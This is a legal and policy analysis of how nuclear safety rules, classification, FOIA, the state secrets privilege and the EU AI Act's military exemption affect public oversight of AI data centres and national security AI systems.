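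### How the Energy Department rewrote its reactor rules

When the department authorises a reactor that it controls, it also writes and enforces the safety rules. This is self-regulation, which is also how the government ran its nuclear weapons plants. Some of the rules are federal regulations, which the department can change only after public notice and comment. Others are internal directives called orders, which it can rewrite without asking anyone outside the department.

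In late 2025 the department rewrote more than a dozen of these orders for its new Reactor Pilot Program and gave them to the ten companies taking part. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the public did not know about the new orders until NPR obtained copies. The new orders were more than 750 pages shorter than the old versions, a cut of about two-thirds. Seven security directives, together over 500 pages long, became one 23-page order.

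The page count is a poor measure of safety because some of the old text may have been repetitive, but the department also changed the substance of the rules. It removed the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which had obliged operators to keep exposure below the legal limit where they could. It no longer requires a named engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system. Workers can now receive a higher dose before the department must open an official accident investigation. The department used to prohibit radioactive discharges into public sewers, with a few exceptions, but now advises operators to avoid them.

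Specialists disagree about the exposure rule. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, told NPR that it was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, thought the rule had cost the industry money but wasn't a serious problem. Both saw the softer wording on discharges as a real loosening, and Huff said it should have gone through public discussion. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, pointed out that the Clean Water Act still limits discharges into sewers, so a company that followed only the department's new wording might break the law by accident.

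The department published the orders in late February 2026, about a month after the first report, and told NPR so in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety. The copies NPR saw in January were marked "Approved" on their covers. That month the department also proposed looser worker safety standards for things like welding and breathing equipment, and it published that proposal at once because those standards are in federal regulations. It could keep the orders secret without classifying them because it had no duty to consult the public about them.

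The reviewers may also face pressure from their superiors. In January, about 30 of the department's experts, with a dozen on loan from the NRC, were checking 11 designs. Executive Order 14301 gives each applicant its own team to speed up the application. The team includes people from offices with the power to approve or oppose the reactor, and its members report directly to the Energy Secretary, whom the President told to approve at least three reactors.

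### State law on bases and Energy Department sites

How much state law applies on federal land depends partly on how the government acquired it. In federal enclaves, where a state gave up its legislative power, state laws passed later generally do not apply unless Congress allows them. Elsewhere the government is more like an ordinary landowner, and state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. One Army base can contain both kinds of land, so a developer may have to check the history of each parcel. The same rules apply to Energy Department sites.

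Congress has allowed state pollution rules to apply on almost all federal land. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act require federal facilities to follow these rules much as a private company would. The President can exempt a federal agency's source of air pollution for a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest" of the country, but it is not clear that a commercial tenant's turbines count as an agency's source. A state air regulator should therefore usually keep its power over the turbines on both kinds of federal land.

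Counties have less power over how federal land is used. In a 1987 case about a private mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit but assumed that the state could not decide how the land was used. By the same reasoning, a state could limit emissions from a data centre on Energy Department land, but a county could not use zoning to ban the data centre. These limits on local power may be part of why officials choose federal land. A press report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes them as turning to it partly to overcome growing local opposition.

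Utility law depends more on who sells the electricity. If a data centre buys power from a local utility, the state commission that regulates the utility can usually review the arrangement, whoever owns the land. The commission would have much less to review if a power plant served only its owner's data centres. If the plant's owner sold power to a separate data centre company, the sale might conflict with a state law giving the local utility the exclusive right to sell electricity, at least outside a federal enclave. The Army says it will work closely with local utilities on its reactors.

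### The approvals for a data centre at Paducah

In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centres, including Paducah in western Kentucky, a former uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013. Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) reports that the department was looking for places with power or room to build power plants, and expected some of them to use reactors. The department asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025.

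The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a plan for Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus. NextEra Energy would build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The companies would pay more than $100 billion and finish in 2031. The July announcement does not mention a signed lease.

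The Energy Department decides whether to grant a lease. If it uses a statute for sites that it is closing, it also needs the EPA to agree that the lease is safe, because Paducah is on the national list of the most contaminated sites. Under that statute, the department can go ahead if the EPA does not answer within 60 days. According to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, partly because of a large plume of polluted groundwater.

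The department must also comply with NEPA before it commits to the lease. Its announcement does not describe an environmental review, though there may be one. Because the project runs on gas, the new reactor exclusion could not cover it. If the department tried to use a different exclusion, its own rules would require it to consider whether construction might disturb the old contamination. An environmental assessment or impact statement would be public. The department might not publish the lease, but anyone could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act and receive one with the commercial secrets removed.

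Kentucky has to make two more decisions. Its air quality officials would need to issue a permit for the gas plant, after releasing a draft for public comment. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the agreement under which local electricity cooperatives would supply the campus. The commission's cases are public, apart from confidential business details, and the parties to a case can appeal to a state court.

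A neighbour worried about a well, or an environmental group with members nearby, could also sue the Energy Department in federal court over a poor environmental review or a decision to skip one. NEPA itself gives nobody a right to sue, so they would sue under the general law on challenges to federal agencies and would have to show that the decision threatened them with a concrete injury. They could not sue over a breach of the executive orders, which expressly create no enforceable rights. The chances of winning have fallen since May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. If officials put Paducah into the federal fast-track programme that the July 2025 order promotes, opponents would have only two years to sue, and only those who had commented during the environmental review could challenge that review.

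Progress elsewhere has been uneven. The department's nuclear weapons agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a project with 2 gigawatts of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department is not accepting the proposals it requested for Oak Ridge, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It has turned to Kentucky and Ohio. The Ohio project, at Portsmouth, was not among the original four but is now the largest. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* describes 10 gigawatts of new generation there, with the investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio.

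### Speed, resilience and safety

The government argues that the country leading in AI will also lead economically and militarily, and that the United States could lose that lead if power plants are approved too slowly. It adds that a base or laboratory that relies on the public grid could lose power in an attack. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll presented the new microreactors as a way to avoid "potentially vulnerable external grids". The risk of attack is a good argument for a small reactor that keeps a base running, but a weaker one for Paducah, where a commercial campus would connect to the regional grid and sell its surplus power into it.

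The pilot programme has been fast. Its target was three reactors by July 4, 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced the fourth that weekend. *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that a fifth, the first on private land, followed in Texas in August. This progress weakens the case of experts who doubted in January that the new rules would help the department meet its deadline. However, the fourth reactor's test was at zero power, so it showed that the reactor could sustain a chain reaction but not that it could supply electricity for years. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official, set a higher standard for the Army's own programme. He said it would succeed only when companies had developed reliable and affordable reactors that they could also sell to civilian buyers.

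The critics rely mainly on the text of the rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (Lyman, 2026) that vague standards leave too much to the companies and are hard to enforce. He is especially worried about theft, because several designs use more highly enriched uranium and the rules no longer include detailed security requirements. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until President Trump fired him in 2025, objected most to relaxing the rules in secret, because nuclear power needs public trust. These criticisms don't show that a particular reactor is unsafe, but a few months of low-power tests without a serious accident wouldn't show that the new rules are adequate, since such tests involve little heat and little radioactive waste.

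The NRC, the civil regulator, is also changing its rules. In August it was preparing to drop its own version of the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use analyses and test data from Energy and Defense Department demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC would still decide on each licence, but part of its evidence could come from reactors that the departments had approved under their own rules. A weak review on federal land could therefore affect the safety of a reactor beside an ordinary commercial data centre.

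## How classification removes information from public view

The Energy Department kept its rewritten reactor rules from the public without classifying them, but NPR obtained copies and reported their contents. If officials had classified the rules, whoever supplied the copies would have risked prosecution. Classification formally restricts who may see a piece of information, including in any later report or email that repeats it. It can apply to a frontier model's test results as well as to a war plan.

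### Who can classify information, and on what grounds

Presidents have set the classification rules by executive order since Franklin Roosevelt issued the first one in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the modern rules, and Presidents Trump and Biden retained it, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the subject.

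An official must meet four conditions to classify something for the first time. The official needs "original classification authority", which comes from the President directly or through a senior official. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. The information must concern one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence activities, weapons of mass destruction, or the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems and installations. Another of the eight, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", could cover a great deal of AI research. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. Information is confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, secret if the damage would be serious, and top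 secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

The official also sets a date for the secrecy to end. The usual period is ten years if no earlier date is suitable, and the official can choose up to 25. Historically valuable records normally lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but exemptions can keep some secret for 50 or 75. Ten years is short compared with a submarine's service life, but if an official classified a 2026 test of a frontier model for that long, the developer would probably have retired the model long before the public could read the result.

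Most people who create classified documents have no authority to classify new information. They quote or summarise material that is already classified and must copy its markings onto the new document. A contractor who builds a test report around one classified attack scenario therefore produces a partly classified report, though the order tells authors to put the classified material in a separate annex where feasible. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that they do not reveal separately.

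A person needs a clearance to see classified information, which is an official finding that they are eligible for access. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information. A top secret clearance for work on submarines does not by itself entitle a scientist to read the government's AI test results. For the most sensitive subjects, a few senior officials can create special access programmes, which are open to only a small number of people.

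The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Officials are also not supposed to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, though nobody can enforce that rule in court. People with access can challenge a classification, and members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document. Appeals go to a panel of officials, mostly from departments that classify a lot of information.

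In a public notice from August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that its classification system has hundreds of officials with original classification authority, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In October the department ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought this could reduce over-classification but also produce mistakes faster.

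### When the government can classify a company's information

A private company's own information is normally outside this system. If Cedar Flat's developer tests its chatbot for its own purposes, an official alarmed by the result cannot classify it, because the government does not own or control it and did not ask for it. Under other laws, however, information about nuclear weapons is secret from its creation, even in private hands, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

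A defence contract can bring the developer's work under the order. If the Pentagon pays for a test, the developer produces the result for the government. If the Pentagon only supplies a classified scenario, the result may still reveal that scenario, in which case the developer would have to mark the result as classified. Contractors sometimes discover sensitive information that nobody has classified yet. The order requires them to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

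The effect of classification is harder to judge when a developer voluntarily gives the Pentagon a copy of its own test report. The Pentagon could classify its own analysis of the report and might claim control over its copy, but the developer could probably still publish the original unless a contract said otherwise. Whether the public learns that a model has a dangerous ability may therefore depend on who ordered the test.

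Officials will probably hold more information of this kind. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that in June 2026 President Trump told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. An agency that helps protect a private data centre will learn about the centre's weak points and could classify its assessment of them.

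### What happens to a Freedom of Information Act request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. FOIA does not apply to a company's files, so a researcher could use it to request the Pentagon's copy of a test report but not the developer's.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires agencies to withhold, such as certain details of the electricity grid. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Until 2019, many courts let agencies withhold business information as confidential only if there was evidence that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court then ruled that a company only had to keep the information private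 in practice, at least if the government had promised to do the same. An agency can apply several exemptions to the same page, so the Pentagon might declassify the results of an AI model test and still withhold them as a trade secret.

When an agency receives a request for records, it searches for them, removes the exempt passages and releases the rest. If the existence of a test is classified, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. It can also classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and the document meets the usual conditions for classification. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

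In principle, the judge decides the matter afresh and the agency has to justify its secrecy, but courts generally accept the agency's written explanation if it seems "logical" or "plausible". The D.C. Circuit's *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice* (2017) calls this "substantial deference". According to the Department of Justice, courts also accept that any prediction of harm will be partly speculative. In one 2017 case, a court allowed the FBI to withhold the price of a phone-hacking tool and the name of the company that sold it. An agency could make a similar argument about the supplier of an AI model.

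*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) graded how well agencies explained their decisions to withhold documents in Exemption 1 cases and compared the grades with the rulings. Courts upheld the agency's claim 76.2% of the time when its submission was substandard, and better submissions did not succeed significantly more often. This suggests that judges rarely look hard enough to tell whether withholding is justified. It does not prove that the documents were harmless, since an agency can explain a good decision badly.

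The Washington Post sued for Pentagon records about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed examiner checked a sample of the 2,000 documents. The Pentagon then reconsidered and released many of them, including the text of an Associated Press news story. Judges sometimes reject secrecy claims themselves. In 2018, a court found that the Pentagon had improperly classified detainees' reactions to the news that they were being moved.

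### The state secrets privilege

Someone who sues over an injury or a broken safety law may need secret evidence to prove the case. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep that evidence out of court.

The Supreme Court set out the rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after an Air Force plane crashed while testing secret equipment and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. Only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the department must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, sometimes after reading classified material in private. If so, the evidence stays out of the case, however badly the other side needs it.

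Under the Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a plaintiff can continue with whatever evidence remains after state secrets are excluded, but the defendant wins if the missing evidence would have provided a valid defence. If the subject of the lawsuit is itself a state secret, the court dismisses the case. Secrecy can also protect private companies. In 1992 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against General Dynamics and other contractors over a defensive gun that had failed to protect sailors on the USS Stark. People injured by a military AI system could face the same obstacle if they sued its developer.

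The judges in *Reynolds* upheld the privilege in 1953 without reading the accident report. The report, which eventually became public, described poor maintenance of the plane and contained very little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005 because details about the aircraft could reasonably have seemed sensitive at the time of the original case.

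### The weapons bunkers at West Loch

In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition magazines at West Loch in Hawaii. They could store nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade officials to say whether they did. The Navy did not prepare a full impact statement because its environmental assessment had found no significant effects. Local campaigners sued because the assessment had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident close to three air facilities.

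In *Catholic Action of Haw./Peace Educ. Project v. Brown* (1980), the Ninth Circuit proposed a compromise in which the Navy would publish a hypothetical impact statement describing the risks of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting that any were there.

The Supreme Court rejected this in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). NEPA, the environmental review law, makes the publication of impact statements subject to FOIA, and FOIA's Exemption 1 protected the classified facts. The Navy still had to consider the environment, and if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it would have to prepare an impact statement for its own use, even if the public could not read it. But being able to store the weapons did not trigger this duty, and the Court could not ask whether the Navy planned to store them. Whether the Navy had obeyed the law was therefore "beyond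 judicial scrutiny".

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but put more weight on the public's remaining rights. He pointed out that the Navy would have to release any unclassified parts it could separate from the secret ones.

### Hazardous waste at Groom Lake

Groom Lake, known as Area 51, is a secret Air Force site in Nevada. Former workers alleged that the government had burned hazardous waste in open trenches there and that the fumes had given them cancers, rashes and breathing problems, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Federal law required the Air Force to make an inventory of the hazardous waste and the EPA to inspect the site. The inventory and the inspection report were both supposed to be public. Workers and their families sued the Air Force for breaking the waste rules and the EPA for failing to inspect.

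In the case against the Air Force, Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the state secrets privilege over ten kinds of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that an adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless facts. After reading classified statements in private, the Ninth Circuit agreed and upheld the dismissal of all eleven claims.

The case against the EPA achieved more. EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, after the workers sued, and gave their report to Nevada officials with clearances. The EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement about future compliance. The trial judge later found that the workers had largely won on this point because their lawsuit had led to the inspection.

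The plaintiffs did not get to read the report. The trial judge ruled that the waste law had no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish the report unless the President exempted Area 51. President Clinton exempted the site in September 1995, but only from the duty to disclose classified information, so the rules on handling the waste still applied. The exemption must be renewed every year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*, and President Bush issued another in September 2002.

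The safety law still applied at both sites, but the public could not find out whether the military was obeying it. Inspectors from a separate civilian agency went to Groom Lake and state officials read their findings, whereas the Navy could keep the whole West Loch assessment to itself. A law requiring safety tests for AI in classified systems could follow either arrangement, and the wording of the duty might be the same in both cases. California's disclosure law has a similar weakness, because a state official without a clearance could not check whether a passage that a developer had removed on national security grounds was really secret.

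### Deeks's "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI will make secret government activities even harder to oversee. She develops the argument in a 2025 book and summarizes it in *The Double Black Box*, published by Just Security.

Deeks notes that the public cannot see most national security decisions and has to rely on people with access, such as members of Congress, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She argues that these people already struggle, since congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts usually defer to the executive. AI adds another obstacle because neither the users nor the programmers can generally see why a system made a particular recommendation. Defence and intelligence agencies already use such systems, for example to look for possible targets in drone footage,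 so an overseer who gets past the secrecy may still find that officials cannot fully explain the decision.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Faiza Patel, 2025) summarises some of the book's practical examples. A government lawyer may be unable to trace the data that shaped an AI tool, especially if a contractor trained it. A congressional committee may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, or why an AI-powered weapon failed, and so may not realise there is something to investigate. Congress may not be keen to investigate anyway, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

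The premise about opaque AI seems the weakest. A reviewer can find out how often a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher by showing it a thousand labelled images and counting the errors, without understanding its internal calculations. An AI system can also keep a full record of its inputs and outputs, which human decision-makers rarely do. But the reviewer needs access to the system and the skill to test it, so Deeks's points about secrecy and thin staffing still matter.

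Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, with reporting duties like those for covert action, and to create a joint committee on AI. Patel thinks more reporting would help but doubts that existing reporting models fit. An agency can report a covert operation as a distinct event, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs were worth reporting.

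### How well reviewers with clearances have worked

Government reviewers have sometimes found serious problems in secret programmes and told the public about them. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. The public report did not name the systems, but readers could still see how widespread the problem was.

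In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The secret surveillance court had approved all four applications. Its judges had clearances, but they relied on what the FBI chose to include. The inspector general's staff could compare the applications with the underlying files. For AI, this suggests that an overseer who can run tests or read the logs will catch more problems than one who only receives a briefing.

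Congressional oversight has been slower. The CIA began its secret detention and interrogation programme in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee on it until 2006. The committee then spent years investigating, and during that time CIA staff improperly searched computers the committee was using. The committee published a detailed summary in December 2014, years after the programme had ended.

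Reviewers also depend on the government they review. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, which left the independent body, which has access to classified programmes, without enough members to make formal decisions. Patel adds that the agencies' own privacy offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. Chief AI officers have conflicting duties, because they must both promote AI and make sure it is safe.

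Patel's most hopeful example is the surveillance court, whose most important opinions Congress required the government to review for declassification. The published versions, though redacted, showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel suggests doing the same for the lists of high-impact AI systems that President Biden's 2024 memorandum told national security agencies to compile each year. The memorandum did not require them to publish the lists. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, President Trump's June 2026 directive has since changed these agencies' oversight policies while pushing them to adopt AI faster.

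## The military and national security exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts military and national security uses entirely. A company selling a targeting system to an army does not have to write a risk assessment under the Act, even a secret one. American secrecy law, by contrast, mostly leaves safety duties in place but restricts who can check whether they are followed.

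The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can perform many kinds of task and be built into many systems. The Act bans some uses of systems, such as social scoring, and has strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and, if the models are among the most capable, test them and reduce their risks. National authorities supervise most systems, while the European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The exemption in Article 2(3) names only systems, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers frontier models.

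### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under the first part of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and cannot affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. This follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If a French intelligence agency hired a private company to analyse intercepted messages, Article 2(3) would also cover the company's work for the agency.

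The article then excludes AI systems to the extent that someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for its first use, or starting to use one's own system. The exclusion applies to systems "with or without modification", so it can cover an ordinary commercial product that an army buys and uses unchanged. It applies to any type of entity, including contractors. Unlike the opening reservation, it does not mention member states, so it seems to cover American forces stationed in Germany as well as the German army.

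The rest of Article 2(3) covers systems not supplied in the EU. The Act normally applies to such a system if people in the EU use its output, but not if they use that output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A planning tool in Virginia could therefore produce schedules for an American base in Germany without coming under the Act.

*Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI systems with both military and civilian uses. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law.) A company that sells one system for both purposes must comply with the Act. If an army lends its image analysis software to a flood rescue team, even temporarily, whoever uses it for the rescue must make sure that it complies. If an army uses a civilian system for military work, that use is outside the Act, but the supplier's obligations for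 its civilian sales stay the same.

*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Act as excluding defence "entirely". This is too broad, because it is true of a missile guidance system but not of a chatbot that both a defence ministry and the public can buy.

### Why the owner of the data centre does not matter

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains that the exclusion depends on a system's purposes or uses, not on who carries out the work. Who owns the data centre, who paid for it and whether soldiers guard it therefore make no difference. A public chatbot run from Cedar Flat would be subject to the Act even if the site were on a French army base. If the French army rented a hall in an ordinary business park and used it only to select targets, the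 targeting system would be exempt.

A defence ministry can also have systems that are not exempt. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a company that sells AI compliance software, treats recruitment tools in defence ministries as high-risk systems under the Act. A ministry might reply that recruiting soldiers is a defence purpose, a term the Act does not define. American law similarly excludes routine payroll and personnel software from the "national security system" category.

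The Act's one rule about the building requires developers of the most capable models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. This duty would still apply if the developer of a commercial model kept its weights on a military base, and the army's guards would presumably help the developer meet it.

### What the EU's top court has said about national security

A government could try to avoid the Act by describing an ordinary police or border system as national security. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in two judgments on October 6, 2020. In *Privacy International*, a campaign group challenged British rules under which phone and internet companies gave bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store such data. Several governments argued that EU privacy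 law did not apply, because the EU treaty left national security to them.

The Court rejected this argument. It held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because a government took it to protect national security. EU privacy law applied because the rules placed duties on private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, however, the Court allowed governments to order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period if the country faced a serious threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to check the decision.

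The Court also defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise the country. The European Commission uses this definition in its guidelines on the AI Act and adds that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security. Under the guidelines, the Act also covers ordinary policing and the work of EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex.

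Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with the case law. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to things that governments do without involving private companies, whereas Article 2(3) exempts private companies too. The treaties rank above the AI Act, so if Vogiatzoglou is right about what they require, a company that supplied AI to an intelligence agency might have to comply with the Act despite the exemption.

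This seems to go further than the judgments. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated phone and internet companies, and that governments were trying to avoid. The AI Act's exclusion is part of the law itself, and EU lawmakers do not have to regulate everything they could. To set the exclusion aside, the Court would have to find that it breached the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It could much more easily decide that a particular system did not really serve national security. A border surveillance system would be an obvious candidate.

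Vogiatzoglou also points out that data protection law applies whether or not the AI Act does. If an intelligence agency's AI system relied on personal data that private companies had collected, the companies and sometimes the agency would have to follow EU privacy rules. A data protection authority might therefore have some power over a system outside the AI Office's authority, though it would examine the use of personal data, not whether the model was dangerous.

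### How lawmakers widened the exemption

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had a narrower exemption, which covered systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes but did not mention national security. The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, wanted to add national security. Vogiatzoglou traces their wording to an earlier response to the Court. In 2021 the governments had tried to put an almost identical exemption, covering both public and private bodies, into a proposed law on electronic privacy that was never adopted.

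Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, circulated an early draft of the wider exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that the draft was unclear about companies that developed a system on their own initiative and sold it only to armies, and about military work that did not involve lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final Act exempts both, since it covers any entity that markets a system exclusively for military purposes, whether or not a government ordered it, and recital 24 refers to other military and defence systems besides those used with lethal force.

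The Council's December 2022 version dropped the word "exclusively", while the European Parliament preferred the Commission's narrower exclusion. The final compromise kept the Council's longer list of purposes and restored "exclusively". The opening of Recital 24 still omits the word, so a defence company could quote it to argue that any military use takes a system outside the Act. The argument would probably fail, because the same recital later requires companies selling mixed-use systems to comply.

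### Does the exemption cover general-purpose models?

Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, not to models. Article 2(6), which exempts work done only for scientific research, covers "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(8) uses the same phrase for research, testing and development before release. *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the current text, which contains this difference.

A narrow reading takes the wording of the military exemption literally, so a defence ministry's system is exempt, but the company that supplied the model inside it still has the duties of a model developer. Modulos takes this view of generative AI on classified networks. The argument from the text is fairly strong, because lawmakers named models in two nearby paragraphs when they wanted to exempt them, and EU courts interpret security exceptions strictly. Another argument is practical, since a model that could help someone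 make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if stolen from a defence contractor as from a commercial company.

The broad reading, which also exempts models supplied only for defence, seems to have few published defenders, but a defence ministry could make a reasonable case for it. The reservation at the start of Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, including the rules on models. If the Commission demanded test results for a model built for an intelligence service, the government could argue that this interfered with its national security powers. It could add that exempting a targeting system makes little sense if the Commission can regulate the model that selects the targets.

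The Council and the Parliament amended Article 2 in July 2026 and left paragraph 3 alone, so an oversight is now a less convincing explanation for leaving out models. The government might still argue that it was one, because the exemption developed from a 2021 proposal that had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added that chapter later.

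The Commission explains the exemption in its guidelines on prohibited practices, but this does not settle the matter, because those prohibitions apply only to systems. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but the AI Office might still get little information under it. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A developer could be legally required to report on a military model while its customer refused to release the most useful parts.

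### One training run and different customers

Suppose that Cedar Flat's developer trains a new model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but achieves only 40% of that on average, partly because it spends time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is legally presumed to be among the most advanced and therefore to pose "systemic risk". The Cedar Flat run would pass this threshold in less than three days and finish at about 31 times that level.

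The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the calculation. These rules apply to any developer that sells the model in the EU. A developer that trained its model in the United States would have to appoint a representative in the EU before selling it there.

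**If the developer sells the model to the public,** it has all the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. It must publish a summary of the training content, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and prepare technical documents for companies that build on the model and, on request, for the AI Office. Because of the systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The public sees the training summary but has no general right to the test results. Article 92, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough.

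If the French defence ministry is the only customer and uses the model exclusively for military planning, the ministry's AI system is exempt. But the developer has probably placed the model on the market, because it supplied the model in the EU in the course of business. On the narrow reading, the developer must test the model, notify the AI Office and report incidents, just as it would for a public model. On the broad reading, it has none of these duties, and the AI Office might never learn that the model exists.

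Even on the narrow reading, the developer could also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model. If one ministry runs the model on a closed network, harm has few routes by which to spread. However, the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the classification, and it might treat restricted access as a safeguard. The developer would have to comply while the Commission considered the argument. If the Commission agreed and the developer later found a second customer, it might have to notify the Commission again.

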